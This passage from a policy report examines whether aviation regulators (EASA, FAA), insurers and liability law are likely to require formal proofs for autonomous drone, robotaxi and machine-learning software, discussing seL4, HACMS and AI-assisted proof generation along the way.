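| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | Medium |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | High |
| VI | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | High |

A fleet of 100 drones, each flying five hours a day, would complete 3,000 hours in six days, 30,000 hours in two months and 3 million hours in more than 16 years. The argument that testing cannot show the necessary reliability is therefore weak for many delivery drones, although it still applies where 3 million hours are needed.

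At level III, a declaration about the design can be enough. At level IV, EASA examines the design and issues a verification report, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. The national authority reviews the whole operation in every case. Some objectives are stricter than the one for design. For example, a third party must validate the operating procedures even at level III.

SORA does not require formal proof at any level. Its closest requirement applies at high robustness, where software that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure must follow a development standard the authority considers adequate. A developer who chose DO-178C could offer proofs under DO-333.

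Proof may be most useful for keeping the drone inside its approved area. SORA requires stronger containment when the neighbouring area is much more crowded, and the strictest form again requires a recognised software standard. A small monitor like those described in ASTM F3269 could cut the motors when the drone crosses a boundary. Its specification would involve only positions and speeds, so engineers could verify the monitor even if a neural network steers the drone.

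### The US rule for flights out of sight

In the United States, the crew must normally keep a drone in sight, and a company that wants to fly further needs special permission. Proposed rules called Part 108 would make such flights routine. The FAA (2025) published the proposal in August 2025 and received about a million comments. It sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 8 December, the day after the deadline set by Congress. The final text is not public, so only the proposal shows what the FAA might require of software.

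Under the proposal, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that manufacturers would instead test their drones against standards agreed by the industry. They would then formally declare that the design complies and be responsible for that declaration (Autonomy Global, *The Fine Print of Part 108*). The design would have to address the reliability of software and hardware, according to a white paper by Autonomy Global (2025). Manufacturers would keep their test data and records of each configuration, and companies providing data used to keep drones apart would keep a record of software revisions.

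The FAA's fact sheet does not mention formal proof. An industry standard could still recommend or require it, and the FAA would then decide whether to accept that standard. This leaves much of the decision to committees that include manufacturers.

The FAA has been more specific about how software must be verified when certifying individual drones. The airworthiness criteria it published in 2022 for the Wingcopter 198 US, like those it has used for similar delivery drones, require the manufacturer to verify by test all software that may affect safe operation, to control changes to the software and to record its defects.

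A dispute over right of way could affect how much of a drone's software can be verified. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio through a system called ADS-B. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would make drones give way to these aircraft, but some aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

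When an aircraft broadcasts its position and speed, engineers can use those values in a specification like those for ACAS X. To avoid an aircraft that does not broadcast, the drone would need another sensor, such as a camera, and probably a neural network to interpret the images. AOPA's proposal would protect pilots from drones that cannot detect them, but it would make the system much harder to verify formally.

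### Learning assurance

SORA has no separate objectives for learned software. EASA has been developing some for aviation as a whole, because standards such as DO-178C assume that engineers can trace each line of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do that for the millions of numbers in a neural network. Measuring structural coverage does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

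EASA asks for learning assurance, a process meant to find and correct errors in the way a developer trains a network. Suppose a drone uses a network to estimate its distance from a landing pad. The developer first writes the network's requirements and defines its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as daylight, no snow and heights up to 30 metres. The developer then collects and labels pictures that represent those conditions, and checks them for errors and gaps. Training the network, choosing between versions and running the final test each require a separate set of pictures.

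After training, the developer verifies the network and converts it to run on the drone's computer. The conversion may change the network's behaviour, for instance by rounding its numbers, so the developer must show that the converted network still performs well enough. Ordinary software and system checks follow. EASA draws the process as a W, with the work on data and training forming an extra V inside the usual V of design and verification.

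Three properties matter most for the question of proof:

- Generalisation is how well the network performs on inputs it has not seen. EASA wants the developer to put a numerical bound on the error. If the network makes no serious mistakes on 30,000 independent test pictures, the 3/*p* rule gives 95% confidence that it makes them on fewer than one in 10,000 pictures from the same source.
- Stability means that small fluctuations, such as sensor noise, do not change the output too much. EASA's guidance calls for verification across the whole operational design domain.
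- Robustness, in EASA's usage, concerns adverse conditions, including unusual inputs at the edge of the domain. Cofer (2023) compares these inputs to the abnormal ones that DO-178C already requires developers to test.

The stability objective is the part of current aviation guidance best suited to formal proof, because a proof can cover a whole region of inputs, while no finite set of tests can cover every possible picture of a landing pad. But EASA does not require proof, and developers can present tests of normal, extreme and disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several techniques that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence, along with runtime monitors and automatically generated tests. In an overview for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists "robustness testing" among the evidence it expects and does not mention formal methods.

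### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

EASA tested the use of proof in Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), a project with Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment. The project's report, published in April 2023, uses the example of a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in aircraft equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to replace the bearing, and the network does not control anything in flight.

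The network takes a series of measurements collected over time and calculates the remaining life. Let *f*(*x*) be its estimate for measurements *x*. Stability then means that

|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest measurement error the engineers expect, and δ is the largest change they will tolerate in the estimate. They might require, for example, that a 1% error never shift the estimate by more than 10 hours. Engineers can choose both numbers sensibly because they know how accurate the sensors are and how much warning the maintenance staff need.

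The project also examined whether the network behaves as intended. One natural requirement is that its estimate of a bearing's remaining life should not rise as the signs of wear increase. A network that predicted 200 hours for a worn bearing and 230 for one with more wear and otherwise identical measurements would break this rule, and a verification tool could report the pair as a counterexample. The rule is much easier to write than a specification of a pedestrian because it does not depend on knowing the bearing's true remaining life.

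According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the demonstrations gave concrete evidence that formal methods and supporting statistical techniques can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and assess data quality. The project linked these uses to key certification objectives in EASA's guidance. It did not recommend particular tools and concluded that tools need to scale further before they can handle models with many inputs.

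The result is encouraging, but the example suited formal methods well. Versions of the network that Collins supplied to the VNN-COMP competition take 400 to 800 input values, while a typical photo has about 150,000. Collins also had a commercial interest, since Cofer's slides list positioning the company as a technical leader among the project's goals.

In the 2026 competition, several tools solved every problem based on these bearing networks, but the traffic sign results show that the warning about scale still holds for cameras. Collins has also worked on generalisation. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound a network's error with a mathematical guarantee, whereas the usual methods give a bound that holds only with a stated level of confidence.

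ForMuLA's results fed into MLEAP, a larger EASA research project that had started in May 2022 and included collision avoidance for drones among its three test cases. An interim report described the formal methods from ForMuLA as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. But the *MLEAP Final Report* notes that several areas of EASA's guidance still need research to find efficient and practicable ways to comply.

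### What is binding in Europe

EASA has published two concept papers with guidance on AI and is now turning them into rules. The papers sort AI into three levels by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 works with a person who oversees it, and level 3 may operate with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A delivery drone that chose its own landing place without supervision would probably belong in level 3.

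| Document | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | General standards for AI at levels 1 and 2 | Proposal; responses to comments still pending in September 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 (June 2026) | Adds level 3 and further AI techniques | Draft; comments due by 12 August 2026 |

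None of these documents is binding by itself. EASA's second concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Existing aviation law still applies to an aircraft that contains a neural network. EASA can also use the concept paper to set conditions for a particular approval, and a developer who accepts them has to meet them.

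NPA 2025-07, EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, is meant to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Any requirements specific to drones would therefore come later.

Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Reinforcement learning is harder to check against data because nobody labels the right answer for each situation. Symbolic AI is usually easier to verify because its rules are written down. EASA observed in the second concept paper that aviation's high safety standards were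 pushing some developers back towards symbolic methods. High standards can therefore lead developers to choose software that is easier to prove correct, even when no proof is required.

### The FAA starts with a cruise altitude

EASA chose to write general guidance before approving the first applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and write general standards later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with less critical functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will cover only software that stays fixed.

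One early project was a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The software is Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a formal proof in their account of the evidence.

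Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, so they know the certification process well and also have an interest in making it practical. They report that the FAA wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained network and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
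- the error to expect in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Expected error and confidence are statistical. Formal proof is best suited to the effect of small input changes, since this is essentially the stability property from ForMuLA. It could also show that certain outputs never occur within a defined region. The FAA's list allows both uses but requires neither.

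### A joint standard that is still a draft

To avoid two separate certifications, the industry needs a standard that both authorities accept, as they already accept DO-178C. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been working on one for machine learning since 2019, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave a target of June 2026 and reported that the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The standard did not appear in June, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

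EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for the rules the agency must write under the AI Act. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and says too little about evaluating the finished product. Sayan Mitra made a similar complaint about certification in general. Formal proof would answer part of the FAA's objection, because it applies to the finished network regardless of how the developer trained it. But better tests of the deployed system could also satisfy the FAA.

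The first edition of the standard will cover only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use it for a network whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. EASA has set a similar limit and will at first reject applications with learned components at levels A or B. It also won't let a developer claim a lower level for a network just because the network is part of a larger system.

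With these limits, authorities have so far excluded the most dangerous learned software because it is hard to verify. This is evidence against the prediction that they will demand proof for it. A developer with a complete proof of some property could use it to argue for an exception, but would still have to show that the property covers everything that matters for safety.

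## What insurers ask for and how liability law shapes it

Insurers could demand formal proof even where regulators do not, because many autonomous vehicles cannot legally operate without insurance. So far, insurers have mostly asked for claims records, driving data and official approval. Lemonade, Allianz and Tokio Marine cover autonomous machines or are preparing to, and published accounts of their policies do not mention formal proof. Commercial insurance contracts are usually confidential, though, so an unpublished one could require it.

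### How an insurer can influence safety

Suppose a company wants to run 200 driverless shuttles. An insurer can charge less if the shuttles have a second braking system, or make the cover conditional on the company installing safety updates within a week. It can exclude journeys in snow, and it can send engineers to inspect the vehicles. It can also refuse to insure the shuttles. Where insurance is compulsory, the company then cannot run them unless another insurer accepts them.

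After a crash, the insurer can pay the injured person and then try to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part or software. Covington's *Insurance for autonomous vehicles* (2023) lists these recovery claims among the liability risks the industry needs to insure against. Such claims give a manufacturer a financial reason to fix a fault even if no regulator has noticed it.

An insurer might, for example, offer a discount for a verified braking monitor or refuse to cover a fleet without one.

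### Which part of a premium a proof could lower

A simple premium is the expected number of claims times their average cost, plus an allowance for rare large losses and a margin for uncertainty. The table shows invented figures for a robotaxi fleet that drives 10 million miles a year. They leave out the insurer's overheads and profit.

| Part of the premium | Without a proof | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
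| Ordinary claims | 5 claims × $30,000 = $150,000 | 4.5 claims × $30,000 = $135,000 |
| Rare large losses | 1% chance of $100 million = $1,000,000 | 0.8% chance of $100 million = $800,000 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $350,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $1,500,000 | $1,185,000 |

The proof in this example shows that the software always commands braking in time for an obstacle the sensors have detected. It prevents 10% of ordinary claims and 20% of large losses, and it makes the insurer more confident that the next software release will be no worse. The premium falls by 21%, but only $15,000 of the $315,000 saving comes from preventing ordinary claims.

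An insurer would struggle to price the effect of a formal proof. Insurers set prices from past losses, and no published record compares the losses of vehicles with and without proved software.

Proof may be most valuable against faults that affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 and will almost always have between 70 and 130. If there is also a 1% chance that a bad software release causes 1,000 extra claims, the average rises by only 10, but the insurer must be able to pay for 1,100. Weightmans, a British law firm, notes that this kind of risk is uncommon in ordinary motor insurance. The Insurance Business article *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches* predicts that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, will examine it closely. Repeating the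 proof for every release could rule out some of these faults before they reach any car.

The margin for uncertainty is large because the records are short. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, usually handle this by blending a customer's own claims with the average for similar customers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* adapts the method to driverless cars. In its simplest form, the weight given to one city's own record is

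*Z* = *N*τ²/(*N*τ² + 1),

where *N* is the number of claims in that city and τ measures how much claim rates vary between cities. If rates typically differ by about 10%, τ is 0.1, so 25 claims give a weight of 0.2 and 100 claims give a weight of 0.5. Suppose the average is 1 claim per million miles and this city has had 1.25. The insurer would price for about 1.05 after 25 claims and about 1.12 after 100. One awkward consequence is that a safer fleet needs more miles to earn its own price, because it produces fewer claims.

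Applied to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, the full method gave weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. It also treats each software release as a change in the risk, which leaves even less data for any one version in any one city. A proof that a new release keeps an important property of the old one would be a reason to keep counting the old claims. The paper's model does not include this kind of evidence.

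### What insurers ask to see

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade (2026) launched a policy that charges Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when the car's Full Self-Driving system is engaged. Lemonade uses car data supplied by Tesla to tell automated driving from human driving. Its pricing models also use the software version and sensor precision. Lemonade promises to lower prices as the software gets safer. In October it extended the policy to Teslas with older computers.

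The policy shows that an insurer will charge less for safer software, at least when it can measure the difference. But Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) notes that the Tesla system is only driver assistance. The discount therefore reflects the combined record of the software and an attentive driver. According to EVMagz, Lemonade declined to give details of the Tesla data it uses, so the 50% figure is hard for outsiders to check.

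Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, agreed in September 2026 to work with Waymo on fleet insurance, general and product liability cover, claims handling and safety research. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that Allianz will insure launches in London and Munich. Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that the partnership starts in Germany and might later extend to other countries. Waymo plans to start commercial service in Munich at the end of 2027.

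Allianz has stated more clearly than most insurers what evidence it wants. Allianz Center for Technology's *13th Allianz Motor Day* (2025) calls for a European "driving license" for automated vehicles, with rules that specify which simulations and tests a vehicle must pass. It also calls for access to safety-related vehicle data and a European database of crashes and near misses. In Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability*, Stefan Sellschopp of Allianz Partners says the company compares decades of ordinary accident data with incidents involving autonomous systems. When Allianz says vehicles should "prove" that they can drive safely in all situations, it means that they should pass tests. Its published demands do not mention formal proof.

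PYMNTS also describes two policies for robots. The Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido announced cover for AI robots starting in November 2026, with premiums about 20% higher than for conventional industrial insurance. The policy pays for repairs, injuries to other people, damage to their property, and replacement workers or robots. China's CPIC covers humanoid robots by the day, week or month.

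Drone insurers typically ask about the pilot's training, the model and value of the drone, the kind of flying and any past losses. These questions suit a drone with a pilot better than one that navigates by itself. The insurer of an autonomous delivery fleet would probably also want to see the official approval and the safety assessment behind it. These documents rarely include a formal proof.

An Insurance Business article predicts that the price of robotaxi cover in London will depend on whether sensors back each other up, how well the cars see in rain and low light, how often the automated system hands over control, and how the company withdraws a faulty update. A proof could help show some of these things, such as that the car always switches to a second sensor when the first one fails. The article doesn't mention proof, and insurers can also judge most of these things from tests and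 company records.

The American insurers' association NAMIC wants more claims data before its members treat automated miles differently from human ones. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the association is asking for credible figures on how often losses occur, how large they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Formal proof could help a little with causes, but insurers would still need data for the rest.

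### The Swiss Re studies

The best-known claims data come from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. When the two began working together, Waymo (2022) said that traditional actuarial methods rely on past data and would not work well with so few collisions. Their studies count liability claims, made by people who believe Waymo should pay for injuries or damage, and compare them with claims involving insured, human-driven private cars in the same postal areas.

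The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo had no injury claims, while human drivers had 1.11 per million miles. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four injury claims, and the chance of having none would have been about 1.5%. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes as a weakness that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers had travelled.

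The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *New research analyzes safety of Waymo robotaxis* (Hernández Dalas, 2024) reports that Swiss Re based the human comparison on more than 500,000 claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than expected from human drivers. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports that Waymo also had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars with features such as automatic emergency braking, which are a tougher comparison.

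These are strong results, even allowing for Waymo's role in the research. With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 99%, but even 70% would be a big improvement. The more important gap for an insurer is that the studies count claims without comparing their cost. Allianz's *The future of safe and sustainable mobility* describes the trend in motor claims as "fewer bumps, pricier fixes", and a driverless car full of sensors may be expensive to repair.

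Even so, the studies show that a developer can give an insurer good evidence for a lower price without a formal proof, such as claims data covering 25 million miles. A new company has no such record, so a proof might be worth more to it.

### Insuring a model's performance

Munich Re, another large reinsurer, has offered cover for the performance of AI models since 2018. Its customers include companies that guarantee the accuracy of their software. If a model falls short of the guarantee, the company compensates its own customers and Munich Re reimburses the company. Munich Re sets the price mainly by estimating from test data how likely a shortfall is.

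Suppose a company sells a network that finds cracks in wind turbine blades and guarantees that it will miss no more than 5% of cracked blades in a year. In a test on 1,000 cracked blades, the network misses 30, or 3%. If it examines 400 cracked blades a year, it should miss about 12, and the company has to pay out if the network misses more than 20. Allowing for chance in both the test and the coming year, the probability of a payout is about 3%. If the payout is $2 million, the expected loss is about $60,000.

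The insurer can do this calculation without knowing how the network works, but it has to assume that next year's blades will resemble those in the test, and it would add a margin in case they don't. This approach suits a contract in which failures are fairly common and cheap. It would work much less well for a car that must drive hundreds of millions of miles without a fatal crash.

Other insurers would rather avoid AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, an American company that writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to systems that produce content such as text and images, so they should not affect most driving software. But they show that insurers unsure about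 a new technology may exclude it rather than ask for better evidence.

### Who pays first

Thirty-eight US states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, according to PYMNTS. The minimum ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. An ordinary California driver needs $30,000 of cover for one person's injuries. The higher minimum gives insurers some power over driverless fleets, but companies in California can instead post a bond or show that they can pay claims themselves.

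Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people it injures, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the policyholder tampers with the software or knowingly fails to install a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to pay for the policyholder's own injuries. The Act applies only to cars that the government has recognised as self-driving.

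Germany reaches a similar result by making the vehicle's owner strictly liable, meaning liable even when not at fault. Matthias Trüstedt of Allianz defends this system in *Liability and Safety*, arguing that a victim should not have to prove a claim against the manufacturer. The owner's insurer pays the victim, then seeks reimbursement from the software company if the software caused the harm.

These systems reduce the need for technical evidence when the victim claims, and postpone the argument about software until the insurer tries to recover its money. The motor insurer may then oppose the manufacturer, and may have to argue that a safety proof it would have welcomed before the crash missed something.

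Insurers may also want little technical detail for each claim. *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (Allchorne, 2026), a sponsored article from a law firm, advises them to request only core data sets where possible. Most claims are for modest sums, and examining a proof could easily cost more than the repair.

### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to recover money from a manufacturer. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by a defect even if they were careful, and an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

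Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist. If the cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as driving logs and test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

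The Directive also requires the court to presume a defect if the cyclist shows that one is likely but, even after disclosure, the complexity of the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A formal proof could help with the rebuttal. Suppose the manufacturer has proved that the software orders full braking whenever the sensors report an obstacle within 20 metres. If the logs show that the sensors reported the cyclist at 20 metres and the software gave the order, the court would look at the brakes instead. The proof might protect a software supplier, but the company that made the car would still be liable for defective brakes. If the camera never detected the cyclist, the proof would not help, because the court would ask whether the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a car that fails to detect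 cyclists probably isn't.

The Directive might also encourage formal proof less directly, though it does not require or mention it. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence becomes harder to use as proof tools improve, because a claimant can argue that an available tool would have found the fault. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to look for any fault that a competent rival could have found. They also remain liable for defects introduced by software updates under their control.

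### Large verdicts in American courts

In the United States, product liability may make individual claims much more expensive. Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles* (2025) explains that responsibility moves from drivers to manufacturers and suppliers, whose policies have higher limits. If a human must still supervise the vehicle, a crash victim may sue both the driver and the manufacturer. Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025) therefore predicts that insurers will write policies that separate the driver's liability from the vehicle's.

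In August 2025 a Florida jury awarded $329 million over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed one person and seriously injured another. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla. The company's share was about $243 million, made up of a third of the $129 million in compensatory damages and all of the $200 million in punitive damages.

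The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on that kind of road and had exaggerated what it could do. A proof that the software met its specification would not have rebutted either argument. A different specification that restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, with a proof that the software enforced the restriction, might have helped Tesla more.

American law usually lets a victim argue that a product departed from its intended design or that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous. A proof is good evidence against the first argument, but it may not help much against the second. The proof work could also help the victim, since the company might have to hand over its assumptions and any counterexamples its engineers found. A jury could punish a company severely for releasing software with a dangerous fault it knew about. That risk might discourage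 some companies from using proof tools, though a company that never checked for faults could seem careless.

Insurers worry that safer vehicles will not protect them from very large awards, which they call "nuclear verdicts". Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not curb robotaxi losses in American courts. Insurtech Magazine (2023) suggested one reason: rare driverless crashes attract much more attention than successful journeys. If a fleet had 90% fewer injury claims but each cost ten times as much, the insurer would pay the same total.

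Proof could reduce these losses by preventing crashes or by persuading a jury that the company took safety seriously. Nobody has good evidence about the effect on juries, and it might be small, because a bereaved family's account of a crash is likely to affect jurors more than a theorem about braking distances.

Legislators could change this by rewarding good safety evidence. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes liability reforms that might ease the rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future autonomous vehicles. Such a law could accept formal proof as part of the evidence of safety, though claims data would probably be more convincing.

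### Boilers, electrical equipment and computer security

The idea that insurers will demand proof depends on a broader theory that they act as private regulators. The best example is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began in 1866 and sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. The engineers could find corrosion or a faulty safety valve before it caused an explosion, and the company had a strong incentive to look because it would have to pay for the damage.

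But insurers did not inspect every dangerous boiler. Massachusetts introduced mandatory rules in 1907, two years after a boiler explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and engineers later wrote a national code. Insurers had shown that inspection was practical before governments made it compulsory.

Fire insurers had similar success with electrical equipment. They helped pay for the laboratory that William Merrill opened in Chicago in 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories. The laboratory tested products against published standards and listed those that passed. Insurers and city inspectors could rely on the list without testing each lamp or switch themselves, and local electrical codes increasingly called for listed products.

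Insurers have had less influence on computer security, where they have often relied on questionnaires in which customers describe their own defences. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems. An inspection could have found the problem before Travelers sold the policy. The British think tank RUSI concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had done little to improve security. Insurers became stricter and gained influence after heavy ransomware losses.

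As with boilers, accidents involving autonomous vehicles are easy to count, and fleet operators keep detailed records, which should help insurers learn what works. But as with computer networks, the software changes often, one fault can affect every vehicle, and companies keep their code secret. Few insurers employ anyone who could judge whether a proof has the right specification, which is harder than seeing a crack in a boiler plate.

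A shared laboratory seems the most plausible way for insurers to start demanding proof. It could agree on a few specifications with manufacturers, run the proof checkers and publish a list of software versions that passed. Each insurer could then offer a discount for listed software without hiring its own specialists. UL 4600, the safety case standard from the successor to Underwriters Laboratories, shows that such a body can write rules for autonomous products.

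The market may be too small to justify the expense for now. The actuarial firm Milliman expects vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision to make up less than 3% of insured vehicles in the United States by 2035, and it advises insurers to spend accordingly (Cueto, 2026, *Carriers urged to match AV spending to adoption*). Competition also limits what any one insurer can demand, because a robotaxi company can go to a rival that asks for less. The largest companies may not need an insurer for most of their losses. For example, Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could pay California's $5 million minimum many times over.

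## What a proof costs and what it leaves out

For most of its history, formal verification has cost several times as much as writing the software, which helps explain why so few regulators and insurers ask for it. AI is now making proofs much cheaper to write. People still have to check the assumptions and decide what to prove, and a proof gives no assurance about code it doesn't cover.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

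The usual benchmark for the effort a proof takes is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls access to the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a fault in a car's video player, for example, cannot affect the brakes. In 2009 researchers at the Australian institute NICTA finished proving that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the commonly quoted figures of 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

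The team spent nine of the 20 person-years on tools and libraries that others could reuse, and estimated that a similar proof for a second kernel would take about six. Even that is more than the 2.2 person-years it took to design and write the first kernel. Testing had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

Another example is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

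The work also continues after the first proof. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains much of the seL4 proof, completed the correctness proof for a newer type of ARM processor in 2024. It proved in 2025 that programs cannot change data without permission, and in August 2026 that they cannot read it without permission. In June 2026, after years of work, it also reached a milestone in verifying a version of seL4 that controls how much processor time each program gets, which a car needs if its brakes and video player share a computer.

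### A helicopter under attack

Between 2012 and 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which aimed to make vehicles much harder to hack. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The engineers verified only some critical parts of its software and left much of the rest unverified, running in compartments that seL4 kept apart.

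At the start of the programme, DARPA's professional hackers could take over the helicopter fairly easily. Later they got six weeks and full access to one compartment of the improved system. They could crash that compartment but could not break out of it. In February 2017, malicious software from the camera system and an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer in flight. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

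A small verified program had protected a much larger amount of unverified code, which is a strong argument for proving the kernel first. But the attacks were tests, and a different team might have got further. The proofs also covered only the separation of programs, so badly designed navigation software could still have flown the helicopter into a hill. The FAA required a safety pilot on board regardless of the proofs.

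### What AI has made cheaper

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest effort so far to have AI write proofs about existing software. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to find crashes, so the team did not have to describe what each library should do. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team used the expected outcome of these tests as the specification: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and the core of Rocq, an established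 proof checker, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology news site OpenNET, puts a typical program at 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET gives the price of the computing. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

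The seL4 team spent 20 person-years on one kernel, compared with a few weeks for the 123 libraries, but it proved much more about its program. An image decoder that turned every photo black would satisfy the libraries' no-crash specification. So would the delivery robot's 16-bit squaring program, because a number that wraps round to zero does not cause a crash.

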